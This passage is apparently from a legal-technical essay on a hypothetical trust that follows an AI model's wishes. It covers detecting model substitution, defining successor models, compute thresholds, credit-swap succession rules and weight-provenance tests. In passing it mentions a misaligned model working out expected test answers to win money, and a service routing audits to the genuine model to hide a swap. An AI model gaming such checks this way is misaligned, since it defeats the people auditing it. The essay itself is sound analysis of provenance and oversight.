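The method did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. It caught this 33% of the time on short answers from one provider, but at most 7% of the time on long answers from the developer's own platform, even when the old release answered a quarter of the requests. This is a problem for the Orin 3 trustee, because substitution with one of the developer's own models is a greater risk than substitution with a rival's. A complete swap should be easier to catch than a partial one, but Mei and colleagues didn't test substitution in more than a quarter of requests.

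An alarm doesn't prove that the weights are different, either. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, the method flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt. It also passed 4-bit copies almost every time on short answers, which matters only if the deed excludes such copies.

The tests by Zhu and colleagues and Mei and colleagues need the claimed model's weights, which the custodian has but the trustee doesn't. The trustee could send prompts to the service from an ordinary account and pass the answers to the custodian, who would score them using the sealed copy. The prompts should look like normal use, because a service that detects an audit can route it to the claimed model while giving other users a different one.

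One check isn't enough, so Beyer's advice about regular inspections applies here too. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 24 services from unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 failed a test that compares answers to chosen prompts with those of known models. They warn that a match is evidence of a model's identity, not proof, and that passing once doesn't show which model will answer later requests.

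If the developer cooperates, special hardware could give stronger evidence. Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed-off area and sign a statement of what they loaded. The trustee could compare that statement with the schedule. Cai and colleagues found that running a model this way reduced output by under 3% on a busy server. The trustee would then rely on the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer.

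If the trustee only needs to learn Orin 3's preferences, she can avoid most of this by having the custodian run the sealed copy and questioning it directly. She needs the remote tests mainly when the trust is paying someone else to keep Orin 3 running.

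## Which fine-tunes, copies and later versions count as successors?

A successor is a later or derived model that the deed treats as taking the named model's place. Technical facts don't determine which models qualify, so the developer has to choose a test and write it into the deed. A model might count as a successor to Orin 3 because its weights descend from Orin 3's, somebody trained it on Orin 3's answers, the developer designated it, it replaced Orin 3 in use, or it has much the same character and values. Each test includes different models from the Orin 3 family.

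An exact copy of Orin 3, or a quantised copy within the deed's tolerance, is Orin 3 itself, so it doesn't have to pass any of the tests for a successor. Any other quantised copy has to qualify as a successor.

### Five tests on one family

The table applies four of the tests to the family and to the law firm's fine-tune. It leaves out designation, because under that test the developer decides what counts as a successor.

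| Model | Descends from the release's weights? | Trained on its answers? | Replaced it in use? | Same character? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | No, it is the parent | No | No | Partly |
| Quantised copy | Yes | No | On cheaper servers | Almost entirely |
| Safety fine-tune | Yes | Possibly | Yes, on the website | Mostly, but it refuses more |
| Law firm's fine-tune | Yes | No | Only at the firm | Mostly |
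| Orin 3 Mini | No | Yes | For some customers | In manner, at least |
| Heron 2 | In part | No | No | Unclear |
| Orin 4 | No | Possibly | Eventually | Unclear |

Descent of weights gives the clearest answers, since a model's training either started from Orin 3's weights or didn't. Where records are missing, a statistical comparison of the weights may help. The drafter still has to specify the checkpoint where the family begins. Developers can improve a product by going back to the base checkpoint and repeating the later training with better data. If Orin 3's developer had made the safety fine-tune that way, it would be a sibling of the release, and a deed covering only the release's descendants would exclude it, although customers might not notice any difference. Starting the family at the base checkpoint would include it, along with anything else the developer built on the same base, such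 as a coding assistant that was not part of the deal.

A test based on descent is too easy to meet. The law firm could cheaply train Orin 3 to ask that the $1 million go to a company the firm owns, and the resulting model would qualify as a descendant. A thief with a stolen copy could do the same. The developer can also keep its later products from qualifying by training them all from scratch, which would leave Orin 3 with no descendants worth consulting.

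A test based on training on Orin 3's answers would include Orin 3 Mini, but it would let even more people create a successor than a test based on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning requires a copy of the weights, whereas anyone with a subscription can collect answers and train a small model on them. The test also leaves open how much training on Orin 3's text is enough. The developer may have used Orin 3 to write 3% of Orin 4's training data, and any company that trains on recent web pages has probably trained on some of Orin 3's text by accident.

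Designation is the simplest way to identify a successor with certainty. The developer publishes a notice naming a model as Orin 3's successor, and the trustee only has to read it. But the developer gets the money back if the trust fails, so it might designate a model it had trained to make no requests, or never designate one. It would be safer to give an independent person the power to designate, though she would need criteria for a court to be able to review her choice.

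Replacement in use is fairly easy to observe, because a developer that retires a model usually tells customers what to use instead. But customers don't all follow that advice. One might move to Orin 4, another to the cheaper Orin 3 Mini, and another to a rival's model. The replacement may also be a poor substitute for what people valued in the old model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. The deed could instead rely on general opinion, as the Wang deeds did with companies "generally viewed" as part of the Formosa group, but opinion about GPT-4o's successor was divided.

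Continuity of character comes closest to what a settlor probably cares about, since a descendant with opposite values would be a strange choice to speak for Orin 3. It is also the vaguest test, and "substantially the same values" has the problem of degree that made the condition fail in *Clayton v Ramsden*. The drafter could make the test precise by requiring a candidate to match the sealed copy's answers on at least 180 of 200 fixed questions. That would be certain enough, but anyone who knew the questions could train a model to pass. A misaligned model might also work out the expected answers by itself to get the money, and the developer could disqualify a real descendant by training it to answer differently.

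Defining successors by descent seems the best starting point, provided the deed also limits who may create one. The definition "any model that the developer made by further training the release" excludes models made by the law firm or the thief, and whether a model meets it is still a question of fact. The developer could still make a descendant that produces no requests, so the deed also needs a rule for when a descendant's outputs conflict with those of the release.

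### The European Commission's one-third rule

EU regulators must also decide when a changed model becomes a new model with a new provider, because the AI Act puts duties on whoever provides a general-purpose AI model. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission acknowledges that distillation, quantisation and merging make it difficult to say where one model ends. It therefore interprets "model" broadly. A model begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and any further development by the same provider, before or after release, is part of the same model.

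When someone other than the original provider modifies a model, the Commission treats them as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, that happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), this threshold never applies to the original provider.

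The safety fine-tune would therefore still be Orin 3, however much computing the developer used, while the same training by the law firm might produce a new model. Orin 4 is a new model because it had its own pre-training run. Orin 3 Mini is harder to classify. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques a provider uses to develop a model, which suggests that Mini is part of Orin 3, but a small model may have its own pre-training run.

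This division suits a regulator, which can hold the original provider responsible for whatever it does to its own model. It suits a trust much less well, because the developer has a motive to change Orin 3's answers. A deed that copied the Commission's approach would accept unlimited changes from the developer while limiting changes by everyone else.

The guidelines are also an unstable reference for a deed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission expects to revise the guidelines as technology changes. A developer that wants to use the one-third figure should write it into the deed, rather than refer to "a new model under the Commission's guidelines".

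### Working out a third

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For many large language models, the Commission's approximation is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose Orin 3 has 500 billion weights and the developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations

A third of that is 10^25. Now suppose one licensee fine-tunes Orin 3 on 200 billion tokens of legal and business text:

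6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^11) = 6 × 10^23 operations

6 × 10^23 ÷ 3 × 10^25 = 2%

Another licensee trains Orin 3 on 4 trillion more tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

1.2 × 10^25 ÷ 3 × 10^25 = 40%

Under the Commission's guide, the 2% fine-tune does not change who the model's provider is, but the company that did the 40% training becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold for a new provider.

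The 40% figure is uncertain because the Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. If the licensee's figure is 30% too high and the developer's is 30% too low, the true ratio is 0.84 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^25, or about 22%. With the errors reversed, it is about 74%. Two good-faith estimates could therefore put the same model on different sides of the one-third threshold.

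People might also disagree about which computing to count. The Commission includes the computing that generates private training data for the most powerful models, even data the developer throws away, but excludes tests of the finished model. It also excludes the training of a parent model used for distillation. On that approach, Orin 3's 3 × 10^25 operations would not count towards Orin 3 Mini.

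A modifier who doesn't know and can't estimate Orin 3's training compute has to use a substitute threshold. For a model in the most powerful class, this is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A modifier who used 6 × 10^24 operations would exceed that threshold, although this is only 20% of Orin 3's actual training compute. A deed can avoid this problem by stating Orin 3's training compute in the schedule as an agreed figure, listing what counts, and naming who does the calculation.

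Even a perfect calculation of training compute would be a poor guide to how much a model has changed in the ways that matter here. Targeted training with 2% of the original compute could reverse Orin 3's stated wishes, while training on another 4 trillion tokens of web pages might not change them. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities, and it wasn't trying to measure values.

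### Small changes that add up

Suppose the deed counts a model as a successor unless its further training used more than a third of the original compute, and the developer then fine-tunes Orin 3 twenty times in a row, each time starting from the previous version. Each fine-tune takes 6 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the original compute, but together they take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or 40%.

If the deed compares each model with its immediate parent, all twenty fine-tunes are successors, and a two-hundredth would be too. If the deed instead adds up all the training since launch, the sixteenth fine-tune is a successor at 32% and the seventeenth isn't, at 34%, even though the two models may be almost indistinguishable.

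If the deed doesn't specify a method for identifying successors, the trustee can't tell whether a fine-tune counts as one, even if she knows everything about it. This uncertainty is conceptual, so it could invalidate the purpose. A precise-looking number doesn't help unless the deed also specifies what to measure it from.

Comparing each model with its parent also lets people avoid the limit by splitting up the training. A single run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations is over the limit. If it is divided into two equal runs, the first uses 6 × 10^24 operations, which is 20% of Orin 3's original compute. The second starts from a model already trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so it adds only about 17%. Both runs are under the limit, although the training and the final weights could be identical to those of the single run.

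The Commission's guidelines have no express rule about adding up successive modifications, but California adds them up for a different threshold. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Orin 3's original run used 3 × 10^25 operations, so its developer would need to add more than 7 × 10^25 to bring it within the Act.

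California uses the total to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate, not whether a model is still the same one, but the method of counting would also work in a trust deed. Adding everything up from the launch-day weights seems better than comparing each model with its parent, because the starting point stays fixed and nobody gains by splitting a run. The drawback is that two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of the limit. A settlor who dislikes that can set no limit and include every descendant.

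### "Substantially modified" and "substantially similar"

Other legal texts use a word of degree instead of a number. SB 53, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The Act doesn't define "substantially modified".

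The California Legislature's *SB 53* also mentions an older state law that requires developers to document their training data for each "substantial modification" of a generative AI system. That law does define the term, as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, but "materially" is not much more precise than "substantial".

The EU has done something similar with high-risk AI systems already in service. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), under a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the high-risk rules apply to operators of these systems only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs".

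Vague wording does less damage in regulation than in a trust. A developer unsure whether its new version is substantially modified can publish a report anyway, which takes some staff time. The trustee of the Orin 3 trust has no such safe option. She misspends the money if she follows the wishes of a model that turns out not to be a successor, and she fails to carry out the trust if she ignores a model that is one.

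Financial contracts also use this sort of wording. Many investors hold contracts whose value depends on a share index, which its publisher may stop producing. Under the standard terms published in 2002 by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, a replacement index takes over if it uses the same or a substantially similar formula and method of calculation. One party or a bank, acting as calculation agent, decides whether it does. ISDA's *Part 18*, a set of terms for trading slices of a credit index, also allows for a change of publisher by defining the index sponsor as Markit North America "or any successor sponsor".

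The index clause has two advantages over a trust clause modelled on it, such as "any model substantially similar to Orin 3, as determined by an independent expert". First, an index has a published formula, so the calculation agent can compare the old and new formulas, whereas nobody has a formula for Orin 3's character. Second, the index clause is part of a contract, which doesn't have to pass the test of certainty for a trust. After *Re Tuck*, it is unsettled whether the expert's decision could cure the vagueness in a trust.

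### Licences that cover distilled models

Companies that publish their models' weights need to define derived models because they want their conditions to apply to whatever people make. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which govern most of the company's Gemma models and which it last changed in April 2026, "Model Derivatives" include:

- modifications to Gemma;
- works based on Gemma;
- any other model that somebody creates by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, operations or output, in order to make that model perform similarly.

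The last category expressly covers distillation, including training on synthetic data that Gemma generated, but the output itself is not a derivative. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* define derivatives of its medical models in almost the same words. Google's newer Gemma 4 has a separate licence, so a definition that applies to one Gemma version may not apply to another.

If Orin 3's deed borrowed this wording, the quantised copy, both fine-tunes, Heron 2 and Orin 3 Mini would all count. The words about making a model "perform similarly" help exclude a rival's model trained on some of Orin 3's text scraped from the web, because the rival wasn't trying to imitate Orin 3. Orin 4 may be a derivative if the developer used Orin 3's answers to teach it the same tone, so the trustee would need to know what the engineers intended.

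Google has reason to define derivatives widely, since each one has to carry Google's restrictions on use. US regulators also want a wide definition when they order a company to delete a model and everything derived from it. For the Orin 3 trust, though, a wide definition means more models with a claim to influence how the trustee spends $1 million. The developer should probably copy the words about distillation only if it wants Mini to count, and should limit them to models it made itself.

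Licences also show why a name is poor evidence of descent. In its *Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines*, Google asks people who build on Gemma to leave "gemma" out of their model's name. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 instead required the names of models built with it to begin with "Llama", even if they were only trained on Llama's outputs. A trustee who relied on names would miss Gemma's descendants and include models with none of Llama's weights.

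### How credit contracts name a successor

The most detailed rules for successors come from credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay the buyer if a named company fails to pay its debts. A swap may run for five years or more, and in that time the company might merge, split up or move its borrowing to another company. The contract therefore needs a rule for deciding which company it now covers.

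ISDA's 2014 definitions settle this by following the debt. For companies, the main rules are roughly these:

- A company that takes over at least 75% of the named company's bonds and loans is the only successor.
- If nobody takes that much, each company that takes more than 25% is a successor.
- In that case, the named company also remains a successor if it keeps more than 25%.
- If nobody takes more than 25% and the named company still exists, the contract doesn't change. If it has ceased to exist, the company with the largest share succeeds it.

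Committees of banks and investment firms apply the rules by vote. In March 2020 they considered the case of AK Steel, which the mining company Cleveland-Cliffs had just bought. Cleveland-Cliffs had offered its own bonds in exchange for two of AK Steel's. According to the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *AK Steel Corporation Successor Determination* (2020), AK Steel had $865.2 million of relevant debt just before the exchange, and holders swapped $567.2 million of it. So 65.6% went to Cleveland-Cliffs and 34.4% stayed with AK Steel. Both companies were successors because each share was over 25% and neither reached 75%. Each existing contract became two contracts of equal size, although Cleveland-Cliffs had taken nearly twice as much debt as AK Steel had kept.

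The result depended on the date at which debt was counted. Three days before the exchange, AK Steel's bondholders received $674.9 million in cash for other bonds, and a bank loan with about $450 million outstanding at the end of 2019 was repaid. The committee ignored this debt because the rules count only what is outstanding immediately before the succession. Had it been included, Cleveland-Cliffs would have taken about 28.5%, with AK Steel keeping about 15%, and would have been the only successor. A deed for Orin 3 likewise needs a date for deciding which models qualify, since models often appear and disappear.

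ISDA's definitions also deal with debt that moves in stages. Rimon's *ISDA 2014 Derivatives Definitions Protocol*, a law firm's summary, describes using a "steps plan" to assess individual transfers. Transfers under one plan count together, so a company can't stay below 25% by splitting its debt into smaller transfers. A deed could similarly count training runs together only if somebody planned them as a series. That would cover deliberate splitting but not a developer that happened to make many small updates. However, the trustee would have to prove what the developer had planned.

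The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees were still using the 2014 definitions in late 2025. In September, all eleven voting members agreed that the French retail group ELO had two successors, ELO itself and New Immo Holding, according to a *Determinations Committee Decision* (2025). In October, the committees considered Maya, a French company previously named Iliad Holding. The members voted unanimously that the sole successor was another entity, which now had the name Iliad Holding. Succession under the definitions depends on debt, however, so an entity with a different name could have been the successor.

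Unanimous votes are some evidence that the rules work, because the members trade these contracts and may lose by a decision. But the committees apply a numerical test to published accounts, and an expert who had to decide which model was "really" Orin 3's successor would have a much harder job.

### Why models are harder to divide than debts

A bond that moves from AK Steel to Cleveland-Cliffs is no longer AK Steel's debt. The companies' shares of the debt therefore add up to 100%, and at most three companies can each owe more than 25%. The 25% rule also excludes companies that take on only a small part of the debt. Mondaq's *Scotland The Succession Event Question* explains that an independent Scotland would probably not have been a successor to the United Kingdom under these contracts, because it was unlikely to take on a quarter of the debt.

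Weights are different because the law firm can copy all of Orin 3's weights while the developer keeps them too. A thousand companies could each make a fine-tune with 98% of its total training compute coming from Orin 3, and every one would pass a 75% test. A percentage test measures how much of a model came from Orin 3, but it doesn't limit how many models qualify. The deed therefore needs a separate rule for branches, meaning cases where two or more models descend from the same one.

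The trustee needs this rule only when the branches disagree, for instance when one asks for malaria nets and another asks for computing time.

Dividing the fund equally among successors, as the credit contracts do, seems fair, but it lets a party control more of the money by making more successors. Suppose the release and both fine-tunes qualify, so the trustee spends a third of the $1 million at each model's request. If the law firm then saves 97 more versions of its fine-tune, each with slightly different training, there are 100 successors with $10,000 each, and the firm's models control $980,000. Equal shares also bring back the complete-list test. The developer could reduce both problems by admitting only models registered by a fixed date, but that would exclude later models.

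A priority order avoids the need to count models. The deed might require the trustee to follow the release while anyone can run it. After that, the trustee would follow one of the developer's descendants of the release, starting with the one that had the least further training. If two had the same amount, the one saved earlier would come first. The trustee would always have a single model to consult, and nobody could gain influence by making more copies.

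The order of priority should favour models close to the original. If it favoured the newest descendant, the developer could take over the trust at any time by training another one. A new descendant can't predate the existing ones, but somebody could lie about its date, so the custodian should record each model's hash when the model appears. The developer might also try to promote a more convenient model by deleting the models above it on the list. The custodian's sealed copy of the release prevents this, at least for the model at the top.

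The deed could instead cover only one line of descent. That line might start with the release, continue through each descendant that the developer puts on its website in place of the previous model, and end when the developer replaces it with a model trained from scratch. This matches how most people think about versions of a product. It also lets the developer choose the successor at every fork, and in the Orin 3 family the line leads directly to the safety fine-tune that answers that it has no wishes.

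The line would be more credible if Orin 3 had agreed to it as part of the deal. The developer could describe the branches it expected to make and ask which ones Orin 3 would accept. Orin 3 might reject them all. In Redwood Research's story, CoCo-Q would have had good reason to reject CoCo-R. A priority order that lists only the release would still work.

### Merged models

Heron 2 has two parents, so the deed has to specify how much of it must come from Orin 3 for it to count as a successor. Suppose Heron's owner set each weight in Heron 2 to 30% of Orin 3's value plus 70% of Heron's. Heron 2 is then 30% Orin 3 by mixing proportions. But suppose training took 2 × 10^25 operations for Heron and 3 × 10^25 for Orin 3. The Commission counts the compute behind both sets of merged weights, so the total is 5 × 10^25, and Heron 2 is 60% Orin 3 by compute. If the deed required "more than half" without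 naming the measure, it would be unclear whether Heron 2 is a successor.

The mixing proportions are easier to check if the company kept its recipe, but a company can change them cheaply. If Heron's owner merged Heron 2 with the release again in equal parts, the new model would be 65% Orin 3:

(50% × 30%) + (50% × 100%) = 65%

In this way, a model that failed the test one day could pass it the next. Further training might then lead it to ask for whatever Heron's owner wanted.

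Excluding every merge would exclude too much, because developers also merge models within one family. The developer might average the release with the safety fine-tune to get a model between the two. Each parent is Orin 3 or descends from it, so the merged model has no outside ancestry to measure. A rule that admits a merge only when every parent already qualifies would include that model and exclude Heron 2, without relying on percentages.

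That rule would also prevent overlap with other trusts. Without it, if Heron's owner had made its own promise and set up a fund for "Heron and its successors", Heron 2 might qualify under both deeds. Two trustees would then be asking Heron 2 how to spend money that separate companies had promised to separate models.

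## How can a trustee prove that one model descends from another?

The best proof that a model descends from Orin 3 is usually the developer's record of how it made the model. If the record is missing, or the trustee doesn't trust it, an expert can compare the two models' weights, or their answers if nobody will hand over the weights. Comparing weights can show beyond serious doubt that two models are related, but it is much worse at showing which came first, and it can't show who did the training.

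### The developer's records

Every training run starts from a set of weights, which the developer's training log normally identifies. The log also records the data, the settings and the model's progress at each step. When the developer makes the safety fine-tune, it could use this log to prepare a certificate of lineage, sign it and give it to the custodian. The certificate would list the hashes of the parent's files, the new model's files and any checkpoints in between, along with the date and the amount of computing used.

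The custodian could check a signed certificate by repeating a short stretch of the training. It would load one saved checkpoint, train it on the next data in the training log, and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Rounding differences make an exact match unlikely. A developer that wanted to name a false parent would then need a chain of checkpoints that pass this check, which is much more work than signing a false statement.

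The trustee still has reasons to want evidence from sources other than the developer. The developer gains if the trust fails, so it may not want to certify a descendant that makes expensive requests. Honest records can also be wrong. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence that one version of Pythia, an open model used to study training, was trained on a different dataset than its documentation states.

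Many models have no record of their parentage. Hugging Face hosts nearly three million model repositories, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that the site lets people leave the parent's name blank and doesn't check what they enter. The paper cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of models had no parent listed.

The trustee still needs records if the deed covers only models that *the developer* made from the release. A thief could fine-tune a stolen copy exactly as the developer would, and the weights would not show who had done it.

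### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random numbers, which leave traces in the finished model. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units, and swapping two of them, along with all their connections, wouldn't change the model's answers. Which unit ends up in which position therefore depends on chance. Two models that started from different random numbers would have similar units in the same positions only by coincidence, but a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order.

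Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this fact. For Orin 3 and a suspected descendant, it would work roughly like this:

1. Assume that the two models started from different random numbers.
2. Take one layer and pair each unit in Orin 3 with a unit in the other model, so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
3. Measure how far the paired units occupy the same positions.
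4. Calculate how often chance would produce at least that much agreement if the assumption in step 1 were true. This figure is the p-value.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers into one.

If a layer had only five units, there would be 120 ways to pair them with five units in another model, so two unrelated models would match perfectly by chance once in 120 times, a p-value of about 0.8%. With thousands of units, a near-perfect match by chance is practically impossible.

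Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the software to record. One of the related models, Llemma, started from Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. By contrast, the test gave a p-value of 0.60 for Llama 2 and the first Llama, which Meta trained separately, so chance would produce at least that much agreement 60% of the time.

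The test also didn't mistake two nearly identical models for relatives when they were trained on the same data but started from different random numbers. This suggests it wouldn't mistake Orin 4 for a descendant of Orin 3 if the two shared a lot of training data but no weights.

In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) calculate p-values another way, from the numbers that represent each token. Their method classified every pair correctly on a public benchmark. Bin Adil and Aamir released a tool that reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model and gives no verdict when the evidence is unclear. In its main test, it identified the correct parent of each of the 13 derived models, with no false matches.

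### Pruning, retraining and disguise

Someone who wants to hide a model's parent can easily defeat the basic version of the test by shuffling the model's units after training. The developer is the most likely to try this, to keep an inconvenient descendant from counting as a successor.

Zhu and colleagues have a second test for such cases. In many models, each unit has two sets of incoming weights that must stay together for the model to work. The test matches one model's units to the other's twice, once with each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling the units moves both sets together, so it doesn't hide a relationship between the models. The test has no mathematical guarantee, but across 141 pairs of unrelated models its results were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as proper p-values would be.

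The test also still worked after fairly heavy retraining. The researchers took a fine-tune of Llama 2 and replaced a major part of one layer with a new part trained from scratch to imitate the old one. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the test detected the parent every time, even when applied only to the replaced part.

The test also worked on models that had been pruned, or shrunk by removing parts of them. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably kept to make two smaller models. Some other methods are less reliable after pruning. In *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares how models distribute their attention over a text, aggressive pruning made two fingerprints based on weights collapse, while the paper's own similarity score never fell below 0.98.

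No test can detect every attempt to hide a model's descent. Zhang and Goldstein admit that some combinations of changes might evade their test, and Bin Adil and Aamir warn that attackers have defeated fingerprints once thought robust. They recommend using several unrelated methods, so that a model that passes one but fails another raises suspicion.

A distilled model never contained the old model's weights, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately count it as independent. Under their test, Orin 3 Mini would therefore count as unrelated to Orin 3, assuming that Mini started from its own random numbers. That is correct if the deed defines successors by descent of weights. If the deed also covers distilled models, the trustee will need the developer's records of what Mini learned from.

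### Parents and siblings

A very small p-value shows that two models share a starting point, but not that one descends from the other. This limitation, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, is serious for Orin 3. The test would flag the safety fine-tune even if the developer had made it from the base checkpoint, which would make it a sibling of the release rather than a descendant.

*Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes a finer test that separates models with independent origins, models in the same series and models with a shared base. The test could help classify Orin 4, but it would presumably put both a child and a sibling of the release in the shared-base category.

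A method for analysing merged models may do better. Suppose three of Orin 3's weights are 0.10, 0.40 and −0.20, the matching weights in Heron are 0.50, 0 and 0.60, and those in Heron 2 are 0.38, 0.12 and 0.36. The only mixture that fits is 30% Orin 3 and 70% Heron:

(30% × 0.10) + (70% × 0.50) = 0.38

(30% × 0.40) + (70% × 0) = 0.12

(30% × −0.20) + (70% × 0.60) = 0.36

Bin Adil and Aamir estimate the proportions of each parent in a merged model from about 500,000 sampled weights at a time. For one merge whose recipe was public, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. The expert needs data from both parents, so Heron's owner would have to cooperate. *FNF* (2026) instead compares activity inside the models, and it traced a Japanese merged model to its three sources.

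The same arithmetic might distinguish a child of Orin 3 from a sibling trained separately from the same base checkpoint. Training Orin 3 to be an assistant moved its weights away from that checkpoint. A child should keep most of that movement, while a sibling should show little of it, because separate training runs usually move the weights in nearly unrelated directions. But the developer would probably reuse much of its training data for the sibling, and Bin Adil and Aamir warn that overlapping data makes the fit unreliable. The custodian would also need a sealed copy of the base checkpoint.

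### When the trustee has only the answers

Suppose another company runs a chatbot that seems to be a fine-tune of Orin 3 and won't show anyone its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether a suspected fine-tune resembles its supposed parent more than it resembles any other model. Tests that check whether a service runs a given model can't establish descent, because a fine-tune is supposed to differ from its parent.

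The tester picks control models that do similar work to the suspect chatbot but aren't its ancestors. She gives the chatbot, Orin 3 and the controls the same short random prompts and records the next token each one predicts. If the chatbot agrees with Orin 3 on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 1,300, the gap is far too large to be luck, with a p-value well below one in a million. The chatbot has to agree with Orin 3 significantly more often than with every control, and the threshold for significance gets stricter as the number of controls grows.

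Nikolić and colleagues tested this on two collections of small public models, more than 600 in total. Of the parents the test identified, 90–95% were correct, and it found 80–90% of the real parents. These results are good but much weaker than those for weights, and they depend on the controls. With only four controls picked at random from the more varied collection, the test was right less than 10% of the time.

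Using more prompts helped the test find more real descendants, but it also produced more false matches between models that resembled each other for other reasons, such as similar training data. Zhang and Goldstein raise the same worry about all tests of this kind, because unrelated models now often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. A test could easily mistake Orin 4 for a descendant of Orin 3, so the controls for Orin 3 should include models with similar training data and a similar purpose.

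Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the order of a model's training data. Developers usually shuffle the data, and a model predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. The tester takes passages from Orin 3's training data and measures how well the suspect model predicts each one. If it tends to predict the later passages better, it probably descends from Orin 3. An unrelated model's predictions should not follow that order, even if it was trained on the same passages.

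The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, but a test can detect it with enough passages. Across more than 40 fine-tunes of two open model families, the p-value was about one in 100 million or less in all but six cases. Three of the models that came closest to evading detection had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so heavy retraining can hide a model's descent while greatly reducing its quality.

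Only the developer knows the order of Orin 3's training data. On launch day, it could deposit with the custodian a record of the whole order or of one part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. The custodian could check the record by running the test on the sealed copy, since the real Orin 3 must show the pattern. A record of the order used in the assistant training might also help to tell the release's children from its siblings. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that the test can use a single phase of training, though the assistant phase uses much less data, so the signal may be too faint.

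Somebody might also send the trustee a letter that supposedly comes from a descendant of Orin 3. The researchers have two tests that work from text alone. The one that takes less computation needs several hundred thousand tokens, about as many as a few novels. The other can work with a few hundred, but somebody has to repeat the last part of the original training several times.

None of these tests is reliable against someone determined to cheat. Nikolić and colleagues do not consider opponents who alter a model's answers to escape detection, and a newer test, *Stemma* (2026), assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade it.

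### The Pangu dispute

A dispute over a model fingerprint became public in July 2025, just after Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. A group calling itself HonestAGI posted Yoon, Chun and colleagues' *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which argued that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 14B.

To fingerprint a model, Yoon and colleagues measured how widely certain weights in each layer spread around their average, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. They then compared the curves of different models, with a score of 1 meaning an identical shape. Pangu and Qwen scored 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, while models that openly descended from one another had almost the same curves. Zhang (2025) reported in TMTPost that the accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice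 in Huawei's code.

Huawei's AI lab denied the accusation, insisting that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab also acknowledged using other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That could explain the copyright notice, since a company can reuse code without reusing weights. The analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir complain that the dispute took place in the international press, with no neutral party able to repeat the calculations.

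Later work gives the fingerprint some support. Zhang and Goldstein found that it classified 99.6% of cases correctly on their benchmark, and Bin Adil and Aamir made it the main signal in their tool. But 0.927 isn't a p-value, and twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated ones would score that high. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Pangu also has a different design from Qwen2.5 14B, and Yoon and colleagues tested their method on only one model known to have gone through a similar conversion. The resemblance is suspicious, but treating it as proof would be unsafe.

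An early checkpoint from Huawei would have been better evidence than either side's statements, because a model trained from scratch starts with random weights. TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reports that Huawei has since published the training code for a later model, but that code doesn't show which weights the earlier model started from.

The Orin 3 parties could avoid much of this by agreeing in advance on the test, the models to compare against, the passing score and an independent person to run the test.

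### What a court would make of the result

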